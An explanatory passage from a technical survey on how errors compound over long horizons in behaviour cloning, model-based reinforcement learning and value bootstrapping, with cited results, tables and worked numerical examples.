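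The loss did rise with task length in two other tasks. It rose when a language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, and it rose slightly in a simple driving game. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex as the task gets longer, which raises C. The expert network's weights support this explanation, since they grew much larger for the brackets and only a little larger for the driving game. In all four tasks the learner had the same architecture as the expert, so it could in principle copy the expert perfectly, which isn't guaranteed for an agent learning from human engineers.

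The theorem doesn't explain the Walker2d result, because Walker2d's actions are continuous and its expert was deterministic. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can't match such an expert closely enough in the sense the theorem's proof requires. The result still shows that cloning can work well over 500 steps of continuous control.

### Acting without looking

Robot designers often use *action chunking*, in which the policy observes the scene once, predicts several actions, and carries them out before it observes again. This can limit errors even though the policy gets less feedback. In the two-system example of the previous section, the deviation x grew because the learner kept reacting to it in the wrong way, and a learner that observes less often also reacts less often.

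Suppose the learner is in system A but has copied the expert from system B. If it observes x before every action, x grows by a factor of 2.15 per step, or about 457 over eight steps. If it instead observes x once and takes the next eight actions that B's expert would take, x only triples over the eight steps. The first action would bring x to zero in system B, so the other seven do not act on x, and system A begins to damp the error by itself. With chunks of at least 30 steps, x shrinks between observations, and with chunks of 40 it falls to 43 per cent of its previous size.

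Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove a general version in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). If the system damps disturbances both by itself and under the expert's control, cloning with long enough action chunks avoids exponential growth in error without further help from the expert. They describe this damping as the continuous counterpart of recoverability. Many robot arms have this damping because a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards whatever position the policy commands.

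Chunking isn't enough for systems that are stable only while the expert is in control. For these, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions in some of the demonstrations, but record the action the expert intended. In the two-system example, a small push to x would show whether the expert responds with −1.2x or 0.95x, which the original recordings never showed. They prove that noise of a fixed size is enough to prevent exponential compounding, without returning to the expert after each round of training. In a simulated running task, strong enough noise did about as well as methods that consult the expert repeatedly.

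Natural variation in the demonstrations can serve the same purpose. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this works even in a system that would be unstable without the expert, provided the expert's runs are spread widely enough over the possible states.

*Diffusion policies*, which start from random noise and refine it into an action over several steps, are a less certain remedy. The randomness of their actions can vary with the state, so the theorem about simple policies does not apply to them. On the difficult system that Simchowitz and colleagues built, a diffusion policy drifted less than an ordinary cloned network, and executing chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further. But Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that a broad class of smooth random policies still faces either exponential growth in error or a loss that falls more slowly than the training error as data increases.

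### Why chunking helps real robots

A common explanation for why action chunking works is that a robot that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to compound its errors. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested this with *delayed* policies, which choose a new action at every step based on an observation from several steps earlier. These policies make as many decisions as an ordinary one. The table gives success rates on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, and on a harder task in which the robot assembles a frame and hangs a tool on it.

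| Policy | Libero-90 | Tool hanging |
|---|---|---|
| One action from the latest observation | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Chunks | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| One action from an older observation | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| One action, with a random delay at each step | 93.6% | 71.8% |

On Libero-90, the delayed policy did better than chunking, so making fewer decisions can't be the main reason for the gain. Lazzati and colleagues argue that an older observation helps because it comes from a time when the robot had strayed less. In their worst case, an ordinary policy's error grows as 2^T over T steps, while chunks or delays of k steps limit it to the order of (k+1)^(T/k). Over 20 steps with k = 5, the error grows by a factor of about 1,300 instead of about a million. On the tool-hanging task, a fixed delay recovered only about half of the gain from chunking, but random delays recovered most of it. The researchers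 suggest that a chunked policy benefits from combining predictions made at different delays, much as an average of several forecasts tends to beat a single one.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) tested more directly whether compounding explains the benefit. In its main task, a simulated robot picks up a table leg, inserts it into the table top and screws it in. The policies took two frames as input, predicted 15 actions, and executed between 1 and 15 of them before taking new input. One scripted expert chose its actions using only the information in those two frames. Another also used memory to pause, follow hidden plans and repeat its alignment movements, as people do.

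Policies trained on demonstrations from the expert without memory did best when they took a new observation after every action, while those trained on demonstrations from the expert with memory, or from humans, did best when they executed action chunks of intermediate length between observations. A policy that sees only two frames can't tell how long it has been pausing, so it may keep pausing until time runs out. Executing a long chunk of actions carries it past the pause.

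If chunks helped mainly by limiting compounding, then reducing compounding another way should make short chunks work nearly as well as long ones. Zeng and colleagues tested this with HG-DAgger. They started from policies trained on 200 demonstrations and compared five chunk lengths (1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 actions) for each of the two experts. In each of three rounds, they collected 50 failures per policy, 1,500 in all, and a person marked the moment each one went wrong. The scripted expert then took over from the marked moment, and they added 40 of its corrections to the training data.

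The best chunk length did not noticeably change for learners trained on the expert with memory. For the others, the results shifted slightly towards shorter chunks. The corrections mostly fixed missed insertions and failures in screwing. They did not fix the endless pausing and realigning, which is not surprising because the expert paused and realigned in its corrections too.

Compounding mattered more when data were scarce. With only 100 demonstrations, learners did best with chunks of four actions even when the expert had no memory. This advantage disappeared with 200 demonstrations, and increasing the number to 1,000 made little further difference. Both treatments for compounding were tried on only one task, so the balance may differ on other tasks. Zhang and colleagues had found that long chunks helped in tool hanging even when the expert had no memory. Zeng and colleagues think this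 may be because the training set was small or because the expert succeeded only about 70 per cent of the time.

Giving the policy a longer memory made long chunks unnecessary. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with memory, policies that saw 12 to 20 frames and used chunks of fewer than four actions reached 93.2 per cent success. The best two-frame policy used chunks of six and reached 90.6 per cent. Each figure comes from 500 trials, so the difference could be chance. On two real-robot tasks, policies with eight frames and chunks of two were compared with policies with two frames and chunks of eight. The eight-frame policies dispensed a single pill in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 15 for the two-frame policies, and slid a slip of paper into a bag in 17 of 20, compared with 16.

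## The view that errors in predicting the world compound

Unlike a cloned policy, an agent in *model-based reinforcement learning* needs to predict what its actions will do. It learns a world model from experience and uses it to plan or to practise. The model usually predicts one step at a time, so to look ten steps ahead, the agent feeds each predicted state back into the model as if it were real. This produces an imagined *rollout*, in which every prediction after the first starts from a state that is already slightly wrong. Researchers usually blame these compounding errors when long rollouts fail.

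### How fast a model drifts

In the recursion e(t+1) = L · e(t) + ε, L is the real system's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two states in one step. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proves that the model's Lipschitz constant can replace L if it is smaller. The proof uses the state the model would predict from the real current state. This state is within ε of the real next state, because ε bounds the error of a single prediction. Its distance from the imagined next state is at most the model's constant times e(t), because the model produced both from states e(t) apart.

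This suggests making models smooth, and Asadi and colleagues report that limiting a neural network's Lipschitz constant helps. But a very smooth model of an unstable system avoids drift only by being inaccurate from the start. Suppose the real system moves two states a distance d apart to states 1.1d apart, while the model's two predictions are never more than 0.9d apart. If d is more than 10ε, at least one prediction must be off by more than ε.

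The theorem measures the distance between two forecasts by the *Wasserstein metric*, the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one forecast into the other. Unlike total variation, this metric distinguishes near misses from large errors, so a firm prediction that is off by one cent has a distance of only 0.01.

### Planners pick out the mistakes

A planner searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward, so it tends to find those whose reward the model overestimates. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the model's estimate for each is off by an independent random amount, typically about one point. The plan that looks best will on average seem about 2.5 points better than it is. Searching more plans makes this worse, because it gives the planner more errors to choose from. Because of this effect, which researchers call *model exploitation*, an agent can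 plan badly even with a model that is fairly accurate on average.

### Measured drift

*Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) measured how prediction errors grew in a simple simulated system whose stability could be set. When the system was clearly stable, the error soon levelled off. Predictions became much worse as the system approached instability, and once it was unstable they diverged too fast to plot. More random noise raised the error but did not make it grow faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 did not make it grow faster either, provided the dynamics stayed similar. The choice of model affected the error less than the system did.

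Errors can stop growing even when a model predicts badly, because if the real state stays within a limited range, even a prediction unrelated to it can only be so far off. Lambert and colleagues note that in most cases the predictions were already useless for control when the errors levelled off. On the simple system, a "model" that always predicted zero had errors comparable to a neural network's.

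In Song and Cai's simulated networks of agents and tools, whether prediction errors grew depended on the model. With one standard kind of graph network, the median error rose from 0.58 after one step to 0.99 after 16 and then stayed there. With another, it fell from 0.0018 after one step to about 0.0003 after 48. Both errors nearly levelled off, but only the second model is accurate enough to be useful for planning.

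### Short rollouts from real states

One remedy is to keep imagined rollouts short and start them from states the agent has visited. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) call these *branched rollouts* in *When to Trust Your Model* and use them in Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO). The agent acts in the real environment and stores the states it reaches. It then picks stored states at random, imagines k steps from each, and trains its policy on the results. A task of 1,000 steps therefore doesn't require a model that is accurate for 1,000 steps.

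Their analysis weighs two errors against each other. The stored states came from an older policy, which matters less the longer the new policy runs in the model. But the model's errors add up as the rollout gets longer. After simplification and without a common factor, the bound on the gap between real and predicted reward is

γ^k · ε_π/(1−γ)² + k · ε_m/(1−γ)

Here ε_π is how much the policy has changed since the agent collected the data, and ε_m is the model's error per step under the new policy, both measured in total variation. With γ = 0.99, the bound is smallest at a length of about 70 steps if ε_m is half of ε_π, and 11 steps if it is nine tenths of ε_π. When the two are about equal, the best length is zero.

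A more cautious version of the bound always gives an optimal rollout length of zero. It allows for the model's error to rise by 2ε_π when the policy changes by ε_π, so by this bound no model is accurate enough to be worth using. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how much the error rises in practice. The rise shrank as the model got more training data, which makes rollouts of moderate length defensible.

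In experiments, MBPO controlled Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, as well after 300,000 real steps as a leading method without a world model did after 3 million. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, but single-step rollouts gave much of the same benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained a worse policy, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from.

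Janner and colleagues found little sign of model exploitation. On Hopper, the model's predicted rewards for a trained policy closely tracked the real ones, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate reward. Short rollouts probably give the policy few chances to exploit the model's mistakes.

### Predicting several steps at once

Another remedy is to never feed the model its own output. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) train a separate function for each number of steps ahead. For example, the five-step function takes the present state and five actions and directly predicts the state after the fifth action. The model therefore never receives what they call a "fake" input, a state that cannot occur in the real environment.

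In the bound for a one-step model, an error at one step affects every predicted reward that follows, so over eight steps the errors count 28 times in total. They count only 7 times for the multi-step model, because each error affects one reward. But the multi-step model's bound still has a term that grows with the square of the horizon, because the outcomes of longer action sequences are harder to learn. In three standard control problems, with up to eight steps of look-ahead, the multi-step model did at least as well as the one-step model.

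*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* uses a model that predicts the results of a whole chunk of actions in a single call, and applies it to simulated humanoid robots with 61-dimensional actions. The model's error grew as it predicted further ahead, but more slowly than a one-step model's. The robots performed best with chunks of two or four steps and worse with five.

Replacing the chunk model with a one-step model cut the walking score from 954.1 to 22.2 and the running score from 629.2 to 9.6. This method improves the policy by calculating how a change in its actions would alter the predicted reward. With a one-step model, that calculation has to pass back through a chain of model calls, and the researchers attribute the lower scores mostly to the unstable training signals that result. Drift in the predictions may therefore not be the main reason.

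### When errors in two parts of a model feed each other

In many environments, the connections between things change as well as the things themselves. A model of a software system might have to predict both the condition of each service and which services call which. A wrong prediction about a service's condition then leads to a wrong prediction about its connections, which spreads more errors at the next step.

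Song and Cai represent this with four factors, two for how each kind of error carries over to the next step and two for how each affects the other. Suppose each kind of error would shrink to 0.9 times its size per step on its own, but also adds 0.2 times its size to the other. If the two start equal, each grows by a factor of 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 per step. Testing the two parts of this model separately would suggest that it was stable.

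In their experiments, models trained on networks with changing connections had about one-eleventh as much error after 32 steps as models trained on networks with fixed connections. They had less error in all 36 paired comparisons. Much of the error on long rollouts may therefore come from training on a world that is too simple.

### What imagined rollouts leave out

Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* that "compounding error" is too vague a diagnosis. They studied DreamerV3, an agent that trains its policy inside a learned model, on a simulated two-legged walker, and measured how far the body's vertical motion departed from constant velocity at each step. The departure was about 180 times as large in imagined rollouts of 16 steps as in real ones, and about 30 times as large in imagined rollouts of 64 steps.

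They then varied the friction of the ground. In the real simulator, the trained policy's reward fell from about 650 at a friction of 0.5 to about 200 at 0.1, as the walker lost its grip. The measured departure in the imagined rollouts did not detectably change. The researchers conclude that the model continues patterns of movement without representing the forces behind them. But each imagined rollout began from only five real observations, which cover less than one stride and may contain no information about the friction.

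A policy trained on 64-step imagined rollouts reached a reward of about 400, compared with about 955 for the standard 15 steps. Other factors can also destabilize such training, so Schäfer and colleagues do not claim that errors in the rollouts caused the drop.

### Long rollouts that work

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest experimental evidence against keeping rollouts short. Its agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. The agent trains 100 models and ends an imagined rollout when the models' predictions disagree more than they ever do on the recorded data. Rollouts often lasted between 64 and 512 steps. A stricter limit on disagreement ended them much sooner, and the average score on twelve simulated walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

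Long rollouts helped because they depend less on the value function's estimates of the reward still to come after the rollout ends, and these estimates were far too high. With γ = 0.99, the estimate keeps 86 per cent of its weight after 15 steps, but less than 8 per cent after 256. Longer rollouts also depend more on the world model, so the best length depends on which of the two is less accurate.

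Predictions could still drift. In one test, predicted states grew extremely large after about ten steps unless the models used *layer normalization*, which rescales a network's internal signals and so limits how far a prediction can move in one step. The method also did badly on narrow recordings of a robot navigating mazes, averaging 28.8 against 64.9 for the best rival with a world model. On walking and running tasks, it scored 80.1, close to the best rival's 83.6. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each set of recordings by testing in the real environment, as their rivals did, but an agent with only recordings could not do this.

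### The simulation lemma

Theory gives a more favourable picture of world models than most of these experiments. The central result, the *simulation lemma*, compares the total reward of one policy in the real environment with its total in the model. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent knows them exactly, and the model's forecast of each next state is within a total variation distance δ of the truth. The traditional version limits the difference in discounted reward to

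γδ/(1−γ)²

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replace this with

1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1−δ))

| γ | δ | Largest possible total | Traditional bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 999 | 500 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

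In the last row, the traditional bound is about ten times the most that any policy could earn. Its proof in effect adds an error of δ at every step. With δ = 0.01, the total misplaced probability reaches 1 after 100 steps and 2 after 200, even though it cannot exceed 1.

Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and imagined forecasts overlap. Each step preserves at least a share 1−δ of the overlap, so at least (1−δ)^t remains after t steps. If δ is 1 per cent, the share of probability that doesn't overlap is at most about 63 per cent after 100 steps, 87 per cent after 200 and 99 per cent after 500. The error levels off because each step can add error only from runs that are still on the true course.

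No better bound is possible without further assumptions. For example, an agent in one environment stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, while in another it has a probability δ at each step of falling permanently into a state with no reward. This risk has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1−δ). For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 50, and the total discounted reward falls by about half.

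Over a long horizon, an agent can therefore lose most of its reward even though the loss saturates, as with the loss of 909 points out of 1,000. The guarantee is weaker still for an agent that uses the model to choose its policy. The model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate that of the best one, so the bound doubles. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the doubled bound is 99.5 points out of 100.

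### Close predictions and impossible states

Most designers train a model to be numerically close, which does not give the small error in probability that the lemma requires. Jiang attributes much of the drift in practice to this mismatch. Suppose a database copy is equally likely to complete, leaving 24 million rows, or fail, leaving none. A model that must predict a single outcome and is trained to minimize squared error will predict 12 million rows. This state never occurs, so the total variation distance from the truth is 1. The model must then make its next prediction from a half-copied table, and the training data contain no examples of what happens next.

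The theory assumes *maximum likelihood* training, in which designers adjust the model to give high probability to the next states that actually occurred. With enough data and a suitable class of models, this makes the total variation small. But when states are camera images, every possible image counts as a separate outcome, and few designers of large systems train their models this way.

Jiang shows that numerical closeness is enough when nearby states have similar values. This usually holds for a one-cent error in an account balance, but not for mistaking the live server for the test server. The condition also assumes that small differences between states don't grow too fast. If the distance between two states is multiplied by K at each step, and reward changes by at most one point per unit of distance, their values can differ by up to 1/(1−γK) points per unit, where γ is the discount factor.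 With γ = 0.99, this limit is about 9 for K = 0.9 and 100 for K = 1. For K = 1.1 the formula gives no limit, because differences grow faster than discounting shrinks them.

Some designers don't try to predict states accurately and train the model only to predict future rewards. Jiang gives an example in which this selects the wrong model. The first step leads with equal probability to a state where only "left" earns a point or to one where only "right" does. An agent that observes the state can always earn the point. But the training method replays recorded actions in the model without using the recorded states, so even the true model generates the wrong state half the time, and its average squared error is 0.5. A false model with a single middle state, where either action earns half a point, has an error of only 0.25. Training therefore selects the false model, although it undervalues the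 best policy by half.

### Linear and quadratic losses

Jiang also argues that planning with a model has an advantage over common methods that learn values without one. The worst-case loss from planning grows linearly with the effective horizon, while for many value-based methods it grows quadratically. Both rates describe the loss as a share of the largest possible total reward, which also grows with the effective horizon. In absolute terms, the planner's worst-case loss is therefore quadratic too, as the square in the traditional simulation lemma indicates. The comparison is also between different quantities, one-step errors in probabilities and one-step errors in values, so it gives no reason to prefer a poor world model to a good value function.

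In *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove a bound on an agent's loss that depends only weakly on the horizon. They assume that the agent's model is trained by maximum likelihood and that the total reward of a run lies between 0 and 1 whatever its length. If the agent learns from recorded runs and chooses among finitely many models, the bound doesn't depend on the horizon at all. If the real environment is also deterministic, doubling the number of recorded runs halves the bound.

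Wang and colleagues' result differs from the simulation lemma partly because the lemma fixes the error per step as the horizon grows, while they fix the number of recorded runs, and longer runs contain more steps to learn from. They also assume that the same rules govern every step, that one candidate model is exactly right, and that the recordings cover what a good policy would do. The planner must choose the policy with the best worst-case performance across the models consistent with the data. These conditions resemble those that allowed cloning to avoid the quadratic bound, and a model of a company's whole software system is unlikely to meet them.

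### Looking again before each step

An agent that acts in the real world can use *model predictive control* instead of relying on one long rollout. It plans several steps ahead, takes only the first action, observes the result and plans again from there. Each observation replaces the predicted state with the real one, which resets the prediction error to zero.

With L = 1.1 and ε = 0.01, a rollout of 100 steps can end with an error of 1,378. A five-step plan ends with an error of at most 0.061, and if the agent replans at every step, this limit is the same on step 1,000 as on step 1. The humanoid robots in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* replan this way, carrying out only the first action of each chunk. When Lambert and colleagues gave their models the true state at each step, the error of the next prediction did not increase along a run. For simulated robots, it fell as the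 controllers steadied them.

The reset is complete only if the agent can observe everything that matters. Suppose each observation lets the agent remove a share c of the error in its picture of the world. The error is then multiplied by (1−c)L at each step instead of L. For L = 1.1, removing 10 per cent is just enough to stop the growth, since 0.9 × 1.1 is 0.99. But c may be zero for a quantity that the agent never observes, in which case that error keeps growing however often the agent replans. Some of the small flying robots in Lambert and colleagues' data hit walls because they had drifted in ways their sensors did not measure. An agent can also fail to check something it could observe, as when a language model treats an unfinished part of its task as finished.

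Replanning can't undo an irreversible action, even when the agent observes the full state. Suppose a risky action gives 1 point per step but has a 1 per cent chance each time of leading permanently to a state that yields nothing, while a safe action gives 0.9 points per step. If the agent's model leaves out the danger and γ = 0.99, the agent values the risky action at 100 points and the safe one at 90, so it chooses the risky one.

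If the agent can leave the bad state after one step, the risky action is really worth about 99 points, so it is still the better choice and the model's error does no harm. If the agent can never leave, the risky action is worth only about 50 points, and choosing it leaves the agent 40 points worse off. Replanning at every step doesn't help, because every observation is consistent with the model until the agent is already in the bad state, so each new plan repeats the same mistake.

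## The view that errors in judging value compound

An agent that replans at every step still can't look ahead to the end of a long task. A planner that simulates the next five commands of a migration needs another way to judge the state after the fifth, usually a learned value function. Many agents have no world model and choose the action with the highest estimated value. The usual training method fits each value estimate to another estimate, and a growing body of work treats the errors that build up along this chain as the main obstacle to long tasks.

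### Acting on slightly wrong values

The older theory is reassuring. An agent acts *greedily* when it picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus discounted estimated value of the next state. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove that if every estimate is within ε of the state's value under the best possible policy, a greedy agent loses at most

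2γε/(1−γ)

The proof starts from the state where the greedy agent loses the most, an amount M. The agent may overrate by up to ε the state its own action leads to, and underrate by up to ε the state the best action leads to. Both errors are one step ahead, so the choice of action adds at most 2γε to the loss. From the next state, the agent loses at most M, discounted by γ. So M ≤ 2γε + γM, which rearranges to the bound.

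With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and rewards of up to 1 point per step, the agent loses at most 19.8 points out of 100. A simple case nearly reaches this limit. After the migration, the agent can switch off the old server or leave it running and lose just under 0.198 points per step. If it overrates the state with the server running by 0.1 and underrates the state with the server off by 0.1, it will leave the server running forever, repeating the same small mistake at each step without making later mistakes larger.

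But the guarantee is useful only if the estimates are very accurate. An ε of 0.1 is a thousandth of the largest possible total, and with an ε of 1 point the bound would be 198 points, more than the agent could lose. Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss in discounted reward can hide complete failure. If γ is 0.99 and the only reward is for reaching a goal 500 steps away, an agent that never reaches it loses almost nothing by this measure.

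### Repeated improvement

Few agents can estimate the values of the best policy directly. In *approximate policy iteration*, the agent estimates the values of its current policy, switches to the greedy policy for those estimates, and repeats. If each round's estimates are within ε of the current policy's true values, the new policy can be up to 2γε/(1−γ) worse than the old one, by nearly the same argument as before.

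With perfect estimates, each round would close at least a share 1−γ of the gap to the best policy, or 1 per cent when γ = 0.99. Progress can therefore stall when 1 per cent of the gap equals the most that a round can lose. The gap is then 100 times that loss, or in general

2γε/(1−γ)²

For ε = 0.1, this comes to 1,980 points when only 100 are available. To regain a guarantee of 19.8 points, the agent would need estimates a hundred times as accurate. If the error and the loss are expressed as shares of the largest possible total, this is the quadratic growth that Jiang contrasts with the linear growth for planning.

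### Estimates trained on estimates

*Bootstrapping* lets an agent learn the value of a state without waiting until the task ends to add up the rewards. The agent takes one step, adds the reward to its own estimate for the next state, and trains its estimate for the present state towards that sum. The difference that remains between the present state's estimate and the sum is the *Bellman residual*.

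Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, derive exactly how these residuals add up. Consider a task of H steps with a fixed policy, no randomness and no discounting. Let Q(t) be the estimate at step t, r(t) the reward and e(t) the residual, so that Q(t) = r(t) + Q(t+1) + e(t). The true values obey the same equation without the residual. Subtracting one from the other shows that the value error at step t is e(t) plus the value error at step t+1. The value at the end of the task is known, so repeating this to the end gives

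value error at step t = e(t) + e(t+1) + … + e(H−1)

This is the recursion for deviations with L = 1, but it runs backwards from the end of the task, so the estimates at the start tend to be the worst.

Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and every residual has a size of 0.1. If the signs are random, the errors partly cancel, and the first estimate is typically off by about 3.2 points. If the signs are all the same, it is off by 100. The training loss, which is the average squared residual, is 0.01 in both cases, so the values can be inaccurate even when the loss is small.

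Discounting limits the sum. The two errors are about 0.7 and 10 points with γ = 0.99, and about 2.1 and 63 points with γ = 0.999.

Residuals can share a sign for ordinary reasons. Xu and colleagues give the example of training that pulls all estimates slightly towards zero when every reward is negative. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and each residual is a thousandth of the estimate's size. In a task of 1,000 steps, the first estimate is then about −632 instead of −1,000. Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates also pushes errors in one direction, as it does in planning.

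Residuals all go to zero if the agent stores a separate value estimate for every state and trains until the estimates stop changing. They remain when one neural network has to estimate the values of many states or when training stops early.

### The combination lock

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether this happens in practice. They built a "combination lock", a row of states with two actions in each. The right action moves the agent forward one state and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses 1 point per step until the lock opens. They trained one learner with ordinary one-step targets and another whose targets added up 64 real rewards before using an estimate.

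On locks of 256 to 4,096 states, the two learners had similar training errors, but the one-step learner's value estimates were much further from the true values. Its value errors grew with distance from the goal, and its success rate fell faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks and slower learning rates helped little or not at all.

Xu and colleagues ran a similar test and found that the one-step learner's value error rose about a thousandfold between 512 and 4,096 states. A chain eight times as long has eight times as many residuals, which would make their sum at most eight times as large if their size stayed the same, so the residuals themselves must have grown more than a hundredfold. One likely reason is that every learner got the same million updates, and one-step targets carry information about the goal back only one state at a time.

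Wrong values also don't always lead to wrong actions. In the hundredth state of the lock, the right action is worth 100 points more than the wrong one, because the wrong one wastes a step and loses 99 steps of progress. Their estimates share most of their error, since both include the cost of getting from the hundredth state to the end. The shared error cancels when the agent compares the two estimates, leaving 100 residuals that would have to total at least 100 points to change its choice. At every state, the number of remaining residuals equals the difference in points, so an agent whose residuals are all smaller than 1 point will open a lock of any length. With 1,000 states and residuals of 0.1 that all have the same sign, it misjudges the first state by 100 points and still never makes a wrong move.

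The cancellation fails when an agent compares two separate routes. Suppose each route takes 1,000 steps, one is 1 point better, and the residuals are 0.1 with random signs. The agent will pick the worse route about 41 per cent of the time, but it loses only 1 point when it does. If the residuals are mostly positive on one route and mostly negative on the other, the comparison can be off by as much as 200 points, and the agent may choose a route that is nearly that much worse.

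### A billion recorded steps

Park and colleagues' main experiments used four simulated robot tasks: rearranging eight cubes, solving the Lights Out button puzzle on boards of 20 and 24 buttons, and walking a humanoid through a large maze. The agents learned only from recordings of scripted behaviour that was not directed at the test goals. The largest datasets had a billion steps, about 1,000 times the usual size.

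The table gives success rates on the 20-button puzzle for three methods. The one-step and multi-step learners are identical except that the multi-step targets add up 25 recorded rewards before using an estimate. The third method, SHARSA, also splits the policy in two. One part proposes 32 subgoals and uses a value function to pick the best, and the other imitates the recordings to reach that subgoal.

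| Recorded steps | One-step targets | Multi-step targets | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 million | 19% | 40% | 95% |
| 100 million | 19% | 71% | 96% |
| 1 billion | 16% | 71% | 96% |

The one-step learner did not improve with a thousand times as much data. At every dataset size, it usually reached the first of the five test goals and never reached the other four. Park and colleagues also tried networks of up to 591 million parameters, training five times as long, and seven other changes, but none helped as much across the tasks as shortening the horizon.

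The same one-step method did well with two cubes or 16 buttons, which suggests that the recordings didn't cause its poor results on larger tasks. But smaller puzzles are also easier in ways other than length, so this doesn't isolate the effect of length. Comparing one-step with multi-step targets isolates that effect better, and the multi-step learner scored higher in three of the four tasks. On the 24-button puzzle with a billion steps, the scores were 16 per cent for one-step targets, 36 per cent for multi-step targets and 71 per cent for SHARSA. In the maze with 100 million steps, they were 36, 91 and 53 per cent, in the same order.

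On the cube task, by contrast, the main difficulty seems to be learning what to do, even for an agent that makes no value estimates. Both one-step and multi-step learners scored zero with a billion steps, and SHARSA scored 21 per cent. A two-part policy that only imitated the recordings, with no value function, scored 27 per cent.

### The price of longer targets

Multi-step targets shorten the chain of value estimates. With 25 rewards per target, a 1,000-step task needs 40 estimates in a row instead of 1,000. But the rewards come from the recorded agent's actions, which may be worse than those the learner would choose now. Each poor action within the target lowers the estimated value of the starting point, so these errors don't cancel out.

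Xu and colleagues combine the two effects in an approximate formula for the squared error at the start of the task:

(H/n) · ℓ + (1 − 1/n)² · H² · A²

Here n is the number of steps per target, ℓ is the average squared residual, and A is the average amount by which a recorded action is worse than the learner's own choice. The table applies the formula to H = 1,000 and residuals of 0.1, assuming the residuals have random signs and the same size for every n.

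| Steps per target | Typical error, A = 0.001 | Typical error, A = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 8.1 |
| 25 | 1.1 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 9.9 |

Longer targets are better when recorded actions lose a thousandth of a point on average, but when they lose a hundredth, even a five-step target more than doubles the error. In Xu and colleagues' combination lock, 64-step targets gave better values on clean recordings but diverged when the recordings contained any wrong moves, even one in 500.

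*Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026) shows that looking a fixed number of steps ahead can misjudge a state's value. In its example, an agent has to cross a grid of 16 squares and has recordings of only two routes, both poor. The best route uses part of each. With three-step targets, a penalty later on one route makes its first square look bad, so the agent avoids that square even though the best route passes through it. The paper's method chooses, for each update, how far ahead to look and which state to aim for.

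### Halving the distance

*Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) shortens the chain differently, for tasks where the agent has to reach a goal in as few steps as possible. The shortest distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C, and the two are equal when B lies on a shortest path, so the learner can estimate a long distance by adding two shorter ones. If it always splits the path in the middle, 1,000 steps take about ten levels of addition. In theory, the number of levels still grows logarithmically if it splits at random points.

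Having fewer levels doesn't by itself reduce error, because each level contains many joins. Building a distance of 1,000 from single steps takes 999 joins. If each adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction, the total is about 100, the same as for bootstrapping one step at a time. Halving does better if short distances are easier to judge. If each residual is one ten-thousandth of the distance being estimated, one-step bootstrapping accumulates an error of about 50 and halving about 1. Transitive RL encourages smaller errors on short distances by giving them more weight in training.

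The table compares success rates after training on a billion recorded steps. The middle column shows a method that learns distances from the number of steps each recording took, without bootstrapping.

| Task | One-step bootstrapping | Recorded distances | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid maze | 3% | 79% | 79% |
| 20-button puzzle | 19% | 47% | 97% |
| 24-button puzzle | 13% | 37% | 51% |

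Halving helped greatly on the smaller puzzle but not in the maze, where avoiding bootstrapping was enough. Transitive RL also matched the best multi-step learner on each task, with no need to tune the number of steps. But it assumes that actions have predictable results, and it doesn't yet apply to tasks with rewards for anything other than reaching a goal.

### Choosing which targets to extend

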